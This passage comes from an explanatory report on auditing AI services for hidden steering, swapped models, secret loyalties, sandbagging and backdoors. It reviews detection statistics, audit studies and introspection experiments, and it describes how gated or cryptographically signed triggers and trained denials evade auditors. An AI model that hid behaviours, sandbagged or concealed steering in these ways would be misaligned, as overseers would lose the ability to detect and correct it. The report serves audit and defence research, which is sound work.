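An auditor can reduce false alarms by comparing the service with many legitimate versions of the model instead of one, but this also hides small changes. Mei and colleagues generated replies from each model under 16 to 19 settings an honest provider might use, such as different temperatures, penalties for repeating words and a default system prompt. They then raised the alarm threshold until none of these settings caused too many false alarms. At that threshold, equality testing and a rank-based test both had zero power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests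 with another model. The trade-off is unavoidable, but this particular result comes from the developers of a competing test, who adapted both methods to their own setup.

Their own test, API-TAIL, is better at detecting swapped models. It measures how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look unusual. For the main substitute in each of four settings, it detected a 10% substitution in 33% to 100% of audits. It flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits.

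API-TAIL fits the temperature for robustness, but this could make it a poor test for steering. The fitting cancels much of any shift that affects all replies alike, and always-on steering causes such a shift. Strong shifts can remain after the fitting. One service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The test flagged another service, which added a prompt and also ran a compressed model, in only 0.4% of audits with short replies and 52.5% with longer ones. A weak steering vector would presumably be harder to detect than either, but longer replies should help because small changes per token add up.

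A test can correctly show that a model's outputs have changed without showing why. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of three resellers. The fingerprint at all three still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers might have altered the settings, shortened the replies or changed something else, and the scores alone could not show which. An auditor who suspects steering would likewise be unable to confirm it from scores alone.

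### When there is no clean record

Outsiders auditing a closed model can usually compare its outputs only with its own earlier outputs. With this comparison, they will notice steering only when the operator starts it, stops it or changes its strength.

For open models, the auditor can run a clean copy, but differences in hardware and software then also affect the comparison, especially for border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found that when a prompt was a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider serving the same model were only 2.4 times those of other prompts. Many ties therefore disappear when an honest provider serves the same weights on a different system, so a missing tie is useful evidence only if the auditor recorded that tie earlier on the same service. Comparing distributions is also a looser check than reproducing a reply from a shared random seed,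 the approach that *DiFR* (2025) takes.

### Why a closed gate defeats all three

Even a perfect clean record does not help if the auditor's prompts leave a gate fully shut. The letter "x" and the one-token prompts used to find border inputs are very unlikely to open a gate for politics or chip design, so an auditor could test the model every hour for a year and still learn nothing about such a gate.

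A provider that sends requests to a cheaper model at random is easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and models it as a fixed chance that each request goes to the other model. If that chance is 10%, an auditor who repeats one prompt 22 times has about a 90% chance of reaching the other model at least once. Repeating a prompt does not help detect a topic gate if the prompt is off-topic.

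But some gates never shut completely, and border inputs might be a good way to find them. In the earlier example, the residue that a probe left on unrelated text took about 62,000 answers to detect. On an exactly tied prompt at a temperature of 0.01, a push of the same size would raise the probability of one answer from 50% to about 88%, and detecting that takes about eight answers. The real number would probably be higher, because this estimate assumes that the residue affects the tied tokens just as strongly and that rounding and other noise do not hide it.

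## Can an audit find a trigger topic it does not know?

When a gate shuts completely outside its topic, an auditor who does not know the topic must rely on chance to find prompts that open it. This may take a few hundred prompts for strong steering on a fairly common topic, but it can take millions for weak steering on a rare one. In trial audits of models with hidden behaviours, auditors who did not know what to look for often failed, although the results vary a great deal with how researchers had built the models.

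### How many prompts it takes to open the gate

Suppose a share q of the auditor's prompts would open the gate. Each prompt misses with probability 1 − q, so n independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of opening the gate at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a gate opens on 0.03% of traffic, Anthropic's estimate for its hidden Fable 5 safeguard, and the auditor's prompts resemble that traffic, q is 0.0003. In that case, 1,000 prompts have only a 26% chance of opening the gate. For a 95% chance, 0.9997ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

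n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000

When q is small, a good shortcut is n ≈ 3/q.

The value of q depends on the auditor's prompts as well as on the gate. If 1% of the prompts concern the trigger topic, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Why opening the gate once is not enough

The auditor sees only the reply, not whether the gate opened. At q = 0.0003, 10,000 prompts open the gate three times on average. If steering raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55%, the expected number of "yes" answers among those three rises from 1.5 to 1.65, which is too small a difference to detect.

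Detecting a shift of size Δ from 50% takes about 1.55/Δ² answers, by the earlier sample-size formula. The table applies the formula to the five-point shift for three auditors who differ in what they know and how they analyse the answers.

| Auditor | Calculation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the topic and asks only about it | 1.55 / 0.05² | about 620 |
| Samples blindly but sorts the answers by topic | 620 / 0.0003 | about 2 million |
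| Samples blindly and pools all the answers | 1.55 / (0.0003 × 0.05)² | about 7 billion |

The auditor who sorts the answers by topic still needs 620 on the trigger topic, and only three prompts in 10,000 produce one. Pooling all the answers requires far more prompts, because the unaffected answers dilute the shift. The overall share of "yes" rises by only 0.0003 × 0.05, or 0.0015 percentage points, and the number of answers needed grows with the square of the dilution.

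These figures assume that the gate opens on every prompt about its topic and on no others. They also assume that the prompts are yes/no questions that the unsteered model answers "yes" half the time, and that the auditor knows this baseline and the direction of the shift. As before, the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

The figure of 2 million prompts also applies only if the auditor tests a single topic. An auditor who sorted the answers into 1,000 topics and tested each at the 5% threshold would expect about 50 false alarms from a clean model. Using a threshold strict enough to prevent these false alarms raises the requirement to about 7.5 million prompts.

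Strong steering is much easier to find. If the push raises "yes" from 50% to 99%, five answers on the topic are usually enough, and blind sampling takes about 17,000 prompts on average to produce five. Pooling would still take about 72 million prompts. Better prompts also help. If 1% of prompts open the gate, the auditor who sorts needs about 500 to find the strong push and 62,000 to find the weak one.

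### An audit for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor's knowledge matters. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. In new conversations about that politician with users who held extreme views, the models showed the trained behaviour about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user held no extreme views, and in at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician.

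The audit used five fixed techniques, all based on text alone:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the opening words of its answer for it, which is called prefilling
- prefilling what looks like a private scratchpad
- dropping the chat format so that the model simply continues a text
- supplying an opening message and letting the model write both sides of the conversation

For each technique, the team wrote ten prompts and collected three replies to each. They repeated this for every model and for each of the five levels of auditor knowledge, adding to the prompts whatever the auditor knew at that level.

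They also used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which AI agents hold long, realistic conversations with a model and then score the transcripts. They ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. The table gives the results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knows | Highest rate for any fixed technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | loyalty never appeared |
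| 2. These can include secret loyalties | 0% | loyalty never appeared |
| 3. Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | loyalty never appeared |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% | scores close to those of untrained models |
| 5. All of the above | 33% | loyalty in 40–50% of conversations |

The zero results are fairly reliable. The fixed techniques produced 3,150 replies at the first three levels, including those from a less selective version and three others that the team trained, and none revealed the loyalty. However, the scoring was strict, because the AI judge's instructions required a reply to name the politician, the condition and the encouragement of extreme acts. An auditor who followed up vaguer hints might have done better, but with more false leads.

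Knowing the activation condition did not help because the loyalty appeared only when the condition and the politician were both right. An auditor at level 3 could pose as an angry extremist but still had to guess which politician to support. Another weakness of the fixed techniques was that many of their prompts asked the model to describe its loyalty instead of creating a situation in which it would act on that loyalty.

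Even the 17% represents only five of the 30 replies that the 7-billion-parameter model gave to direct questions. The other four techniques never got that model to reveal the loyalty at level 4. Over all five techniques, the three main models revealed it in only 3% to 6% of replies at that level.

### False positives from clean models

An audit also has to avoid flagging models that have no secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger ran the same tests on the original Qwen models, which had none. After the team checked the results by hand, the fixed techniques found nothing at any level. The manual check mattered because only 71 of the judge's 106 accusations across all the models were correct.

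Petri separated the models less clearly. At level 5, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal. An auditor who only counted such replies would have identified the wrong model as the loyal one. Petri's agents posed as furious supporters of the politician and pressed for help, and a small model may go along with this whoever benefits.

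Changing the politician's name is a better test. When the team repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, three of Petri's four scores were higher for the real trigger. The fixed techniques' results were also higher for the real trigger, at 18% compared with 4% to 8% for the others. At level 4, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the names.

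In principle, an auditor could therefore find the beneficiary by trying every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list of candidates, and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

Three other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model were even harder to detect. When the conditions were right, they showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of conversations, almost as often as the main version, but Petri triggered it in only three of 60 conversations at level 5. Yet on ordinary text they diverged from the original model about five times as much as the main version did, which fits the earlier point that average divergence is a poor guide to detectability.

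### What carries over to steering

Lamerton and Roger changed their models' weights, which steering does not do, so their detection rates do not apply directly to steering. But the main obstacle is the same whether an operator uses training or a gate, because the auditor has to create the right conditions before any unusual behaviour appears.

In some ways gated steering should be harder to find than fine-tuning, because a fully shut gate leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. Fine-tuning slightly changed the models' behaviour everywhere. On ordinary conversations, the main 7-billion-parameter model diverged from the original by 0.0043 nats per token, or about 1.3 nats over a 300-token reply. An auditor who could compute both models' probabilities would need only a few ordinary replies to establish that someone had changed the model, though not how.

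Direct questions should also work less well on steered models than on fine-tuned ones, which can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned. If a question about hidden loyalties does not trigger the steering, the answer comes from the original model, which has no hidden loyalty. Auditors also have no poisoned training set to inspect. In the loyalty study, an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total.

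A steering gate may be easier to find than the trained loyalty in other ways. The loyalty required a particular kind of user, wish and politician. A simple topic gate might open whenever a prompt mentions the politician, even if an auditor is asking a hostile question. Gates also open by mistake, so a few hundred random prompts may be enough to reveal strong steering.

### Other audits without access to internals

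Auditors have done better against some other hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

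With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Giving it a summary of Petri's conversations lowered this to 30.9%, partly because the agent followed Petri's leads instead of exploring on its own. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by having a second model write many different openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

These rates are much higher than Lamerton and Roger's, but several of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, where no gate hides them, and the agent had ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark had a behaviour to find, so the results give little evidence about false alarms on clean models.

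One of the behaviours is closer to gated steering. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

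That method works because training on such conversations had made the model likely to reproduce them. A steering operator does not train the model on conversations about the trigger topic, so the model would have nothing similar to reproduce. The way models were trained made a large difference to audit results throughout AuditBench. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

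A hint about the kind of behaviour helps, but auditing agents still miss it in most sessions. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained one small Llama model to favour owls when asked about animals, and another to favour the soft drink Fanta. They instructed Petri to look for hidden preferences without saying what these concerned. Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The AuditBench agent identified them in 13% and 17%. These rates are probably higher than for a secret political loyalty because a favourite animal or drink is an obvious thing to ask about.

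If a third of sessions succeed and the sessions are independent, at least one of five will succeed 87% of the time. But the failed sessions may report preferences that are not real, and the auditor cannot tell which report to believe. Talaei and colleagues therefore measure the share of sessions that succeed rather than score the auditor on its best session.

An automated search can find many hidden behaviours when they are broad enough. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

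A set of standard attacks failed against models with narrower trigger conditions in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The five models behaved badly, for instance by leaving out obvious safety warnings, only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. The team tried ten attacks on each model and on a clean counterpart, collecting 100 replies per attack. The attacks drew out the bad behaviour from both at indistinguishable rates.

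### Audits with access to internals or training

In AuditBench, tools that read or altered a model's activations raised average success only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. Steering the audited model towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

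One exception was a model that criticised AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But two of the text-based tools each raised the number to 15.

Examining a model's internals is of little use if the hidden behaviour is inactive during the audit. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares ways of extracting a secret that researchers have trained a model to keep. On direct questions, tools that read activations did better than simple questioning but worse than prefilling. The model could refuse to answer without using the secret internally, so its activations often held no trace of it. Conditional steering poses the same problem when none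 of the auditor's prompts trigger it.

The most realistic contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), had people on both sides. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. Anthropic's hidden Fable safeguard similarly made answers worse on chosen subjects.

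The auditors first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly judged all three honest models to be underperforming. The other team had given the honest models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The replies gave the auditors little evidence because the underperformers had learned to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. Probes of the activations indicated deception in one of the underperformers, but the oddities set off the same probes in honest models.

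With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Training can undo a habit stored in the weights, but it probably would not work on a steered service, because the operator would still be adding the steering vector afterwards.

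Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar contest in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

Two newer methods use training to make a hidden behaviour visible without finding its trigger. Talaei and colleagues attached a small trainable component to a clean copy of the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The component was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly copied the most consistent one and exaggerated it. Petri then identified the preference for owls in 70% of sessions and the preference for Fanta in every session.

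The method needs the original model and the suspect model's token probabilities. It exaggerates the small shifts that fine-tuning causes in those probabilities, even on unrelated prompts. A leaky gate or an always-on vector with a narrow effect also causes small shifts, so the method is worth trying on both. If a gate shuts completely, the probabilities on unrelated prompts don't change, so the method can't detect it from those prompts.

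Kane and colleagues trained a small fraction of each model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour. All five models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it faster than their clean counterparts, which made it possible to tell them apart. The auditor does not need to know the trigger but must guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it. The team did not measure how often the method gives false alarms. The method would probably miss gated steering, because the behaviour is not in the weights.

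### A trigger that no efficient test can find

All these auditors had some chance of finding the hidden behaviour by accident. A backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a trigger, can reduce that chance to almost zero. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. An auditor who tests only the model's behaviour would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

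A fast enough search could still get through 2.5 billion phrases. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors that no practical search could find. Their proof relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

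The backdoored model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so an auditor cannot do this in any feasible amount of time, even with unlimited access to the original for comparison.

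The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. A signature makes q in the coverage formula very small. If only one 256-bit string is valid for a given message, a random guess succeeds with probability about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Access to the model's internals helps an auditor, but only partly. Reading the model's full description would reveal the signature check but not an input that passes it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even by reading every weight, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer.

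The theorem concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to steering. The operator controls the serving software, which could check for a signature as easily as for a topic. An audit based on replies alone therefore cannot certify that a service never steers anyone.

### Why steering aimed at the public is easier to find

The theorem offers little protection from detection to an operator who wants to influence ordinary users. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor can respond only to a vanishingly small share of ordinary inputs. In their example, a crooked company builds a bank's loan-approval model and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The limit doesn't matter there because each customer knowingly submits a special input. People who ask a chatbot about an election or a washing machine don't attach a signature,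 so steering meant for them has to act on the requests they normally write.

An auditor can write those requests too. If the auditor's prompts are a fair sample of real traffic, q equals the share of that traffic that opens the gate. When that share is 0.03%, an auditor who sorts the answers by topic needs about 2 million prompts to find a five-point shift. This is expensive, but cryptography does not prevent it.

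Steering is easier to find when it covers a wider topic. In a service that gives a billion yes/no answers, a five-point shift on 0.03% of them changes only 15,000. If the operator widens the topic to 3% of traffic, the shift changes 1.5 million answers, but the auditor needs about 21,000 prompts to find it instead of 2 million.

Once the auditor has found some prompts that open the gate, mapping the rest of the topic should be much easier. Kaneko (2026) proved a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule with whatever procedure taught it to the model.

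In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker's version of a simple secret rule was 86% to 94% accurate, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was too complex to learn, the defender did no better than chance, and neither did the attacker's backdoor on new inputs.

The proof does not cover every gate, because a steering operator can program one directly. But many published gates learn their topic from labelled examples, and the toxicity probe described earlier needed only 64 sentences. An auditor with a similar number of correctly labelled prompts could probably build a rough copy of such a gate. Getting those labels is hard, because when steering is weak the auditor cannot tell from one reply whether the gate was open.

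The argument that auditors can write whatever users write also has exceptions. An operator who selects users by account can leave a suspected auditor unsteered, whatever the auditor asks. Some requests are also hard to imitate, because a developer of the kind Anthropic's Fable safeguard targeted may include a large private codebase and hours of earlier conversation. An outsider can easily ask about training a language model, but that question may not trigger a gate that responds to the developer's actual work.

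## Does steering leave traces inside the model?

Steering changes the residual stream wherever the operator applies it, even when the reply is the same. An auditor who can read genuine activations can therefore look for the added vector instead of inferring it from answers. The auditor still has to distinguish the vector from ordinary variation between prompts, and trust whoever supplies the activations.

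### The best test for a known vector

If an auditor has the weight file and the full prompt, the simplest check is subtraction. The weights and the tokens determine the activations, apart from small variations due to rounding and hardware. Steering leaves the weight file unchanged, so the auditor can use it to run the same tokens without steering and subtract the result from the recorded stream. At the layer where the operator steers, the difference is αv, the steering vector multiplied by its strength.

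Without the weights or the full prompt, the auditor has to judge whether a recorded stream looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive the best possible test for this case. They assume that the unsteered stream varies around an expected value μ in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) way with covariance S. The covariance is a table of how much each number in the stream varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The test calculates

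s = vᵀS⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. In words: subtract the expected stream, scale down the directions that normally vary a lot, and measure how much of the remainder points along v. Engineers call this a matched filter. Under these assumptions, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer steered runs. Its power depends on the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀS⁻¹v)

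This is the average shift that steering causes in s, divided by the standard deviation of s. Doubling the strength doubles it.

The direction of the push can matter more than its strength. Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The table shows how often the test detects each of four pushes when it raises false alarms on 5% of clean runs.

| Normal variation | Push | SNR | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
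| Independent, standard deviations 10 and 1 | (2, 0) | 0.2 | 7% |
| Independent, standard deviations 10 and 1 | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 64% |
| Both standard deviations 1, correlation 0.9 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 27% |
| Both standard deviations 1, correlation 0.9 | (1, −1) | 4.5 | over 99% |

The pushes in the top two rows are equally long, but one lies along a direction that already varies a lot, so the test detects it hardly more often than it gives a false alarm. In the bottom two rows, the numbers normally rise and fall together, so moving them in opposite directions stands out even though each number on its own still looks ordinary.

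If the steering is always on, the auditor can also average over many runs. Averaging n independent runs multiplies the SNR by √n, so detecting the push 80% of the time takes about 6.2/SNR² runs, or about 155 for the push in the top row.

All this assumes that the auditor knows v. An auditor who doesn't has to look for unusual values in every direction at once, and the noise in all those directions makes the push harder to detect. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a standard test of this kind needs an SNR of about 15 to perform as well as the matched filter does at 2.5, so the push has to be about six times as strong to be detected equally well.

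### Training a model to report steering

In a study first posted in November 2025, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injected vectors, using vectors for 500 concepts. During training, they added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector that the model had to name. The rest contained a vector that did not match the concept suggested in the prompt, a random vector of the same length, or no vector.

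They then tested the models on 121 concepts absent from the training. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of injections, the rate mentioned earlier, while Llama 3 8B reported 43.3%. Size does not explain the gap, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Before training, no model reported more than 8.1% of injections.

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the main test. But with only 125 clean runs, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 2.4% would have about a 5% chance of raising none. In a separate experiment that varied where in the prompt the vector was added, Gemma raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of clean runs.

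Detection also depended heavily on strength. Gemma reported none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Strength 1 is already substantial, because it adds the full difference of means. The matched-filter formula predicts a gentler rise, and fitting it to the two higher rates would give about 29% at strength 0.5. Weak injections may therefore be even harder for a trained model to report than the formula predicts.

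The formula also predicted that detection depends on direction, and the results fit this well. The team made vectors with other methods and rescaled them to the same length. Five methods gave vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, and Gemma reported 64% to 96% of them. For three methods with similarities below 0.3, it reported 1% to 9%. The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, not tampering in general, so if it reported nothing, that would be weak evidence that nobody was steering it.

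Training also made the models worse at other tasks, and Gemma's performance fell the most. Applying only part of the weight change to Gemma restored some of the lost ability, but reducing the change further eventually weakened detection too.

| Share of the weight change applied | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
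| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| None | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |

Detection did not help the models resist steering either. The team steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before. This was partly because untrained models often produced garbled text at high strengths, while trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. Training also weakened safety. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of a set of harmful requests after training, up from 1% before. An operator would have little reason to serve such a model to the public, and an outsider cannot retrain a closed model.

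Gemma's internal activations may be more useful to an auditor than its reports. The vectors for different concepts had different directions, but the later layers rotated the changes they caused towards one shared direction. The changes' average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. The untrained model also carried the injected vector forward predictably, though towards a different direction, so training seems to have redirected an existing trace to where the model could use it in an answer. An outside auditor could look for the trace without retraining the model.

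### What untrained models report

If models could reliably report steering without being trained to, an auditor could detect it just by asking them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told each model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then added vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

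At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. At low strengths the models typically reported nothing, and at high strengths they wrote incoherently or kept returning to the injected concept. Sometimes a model denied the injection while plainly showing its effect. When injected with the vector for "ocean", one model denied having any injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

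Detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the vector.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found an even larger effect of wording. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the opening of a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about it. With a plain question, steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a transformer might have access to its earlier states, steering raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. But a similar document cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. So an auditor cannot assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

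The Qwen model's activations also contained more evidence of steering than its answers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Steered and clean runs differed most around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and the difference shrank in the final layers.

One possible reason models fail to report steering is that companies train them to deny having unusual internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment by Macar and colleagues on a Gemma model, in which removing directions associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that could produce such denials. In three model families, one small group of attention heads (components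 that move information between tokens) influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the location to report. Interfering with the first group could suppress the report even when the location was available. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered it.

A model's "yes" when asked whether it has been steered is also ambiguous. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often classed these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to anything unusual rather than to steering in particular. This fits the Qwen experiments, where the model did about as well when the prompt included the false claim that researchers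 had changed its weights.

### Reading the activations from outside

A separate classifier can extract more information from the same activations than the model's own answers reveal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal state of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, for example by rescaling part of it or adding noise, then asked each model whether anything had changed. Over more than 11,000 paired trials, the answers separated altered runs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.5007, no better than guessing.

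A linear probe trained on the activations distinguished altered runs from clean ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. When Ferrara trained the probe on deeper layers, up to the last one before the answer, it made no errors on new examples. Because the trace persisted into later layers, an auditor might not need to know which layer the operator steers.

These models did worse than those Lindsey and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, probably because they were smaller and most of the changes were not concept vectors. The probe results show that the models contained the information they failed to report.

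Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, made a similar comparison with a harder question. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of one of them. They asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a probe on 288 labelled examples to identify the sentence from the residual stream. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

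| Model and place of injection | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |

When the team injected the vector at layer 6 of the released model instead, the model's own accuracy fell to 37.7%. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The architecture alone therefore passes some of the trace on to later tokens, so the trace does not depend on the model having learned anything about itself.

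However, Rubin and colleagues added a vector four times as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer. We can infer little from their accuracy about the weak steering that an operator would use to stay unnoticed.

These probes were also trained on labelled examples of the same kind of tampering they were tested on. An auditor of a real service would usually have only clean examples. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated only on clean runs flagged all steered runs in one task and 92.4% in another, with false alarms on 2.6% and 9.9% of clean runs, respectively.

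Those false-alarm rates would be a serious problem if steering were rare. If a gate opens on 0.03% of prompts, a detector with a 2.6% false-alarm rate would flag about three steered runs and 260 clean ones among 10,000 ordinary prompts. An auditor who has the weight file can determine by subtraction whether each flagged run was steered, so the detector is more useful for choosing which runs to check than for proving that an operator steers.

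### Why no prompt produces the same activations

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can make the unsteered model produce the same activations as steering does. "Non-surjective" means that prompts cannot produce every possible activation. In principle, an auditor can therefore refute an operator who blames a hidden system prompt for a steered model's odd activations.

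A model can receive only a finite number of different prompts because its context window is limited, while its activations can in theory take any value in a continuous space. Suppose an activation were a single number and the only possible prompts produced 1.37, 2.05 and 4.81. Steering that adds 0.5 would give 1.87, 2.55 and 5.31, which no prompt can produce. A steered value could match an unsteered one only if the added number exactly equalled the difference between two of the original values.

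Real steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so a steered stream can exactly match an unsteered one. For example, if an operator subtracts the stream on prompt B from the stream on prompt A and adds the difference back on prompt B, the result is the stream on prompt A. The theorem for difference-of-means vectors avoids this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side.

Mishra and colleagues treat the distance between the steered stream on one prompt and the ordinary stream on another as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so the second case holds. The result covers models that start from random weights and train for a finite number of steps. Even if someone designs a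 vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

The team also tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using a search algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activations match. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

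This could help an auditor answer one of the hardest questions, whether steering or hidden text caused a change. If the auditor has the real weights and the exact activations at every position, and the search finds no matching token, a hidden prompt alone cannot explain the activations. Altered weights still could, so the auditor must also check that the operator is serving the weights in the file.

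The theorem does not establish how far steered activations lie from ordinary ones. No prompt can reproduce even a push of one millionth of the usual strength, but a push that small could disappear in rounding. The proof does not cover quantized models, although the team's experiments gave the same result on a model with four-bit weights. The team leaves open how close a prompt can come to matching steered activations. When they picked the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt or something very close to it. Steered activations can therefore be impossible to produce with a prompt and still look statistically normal, like those in the top row of the two-number example.

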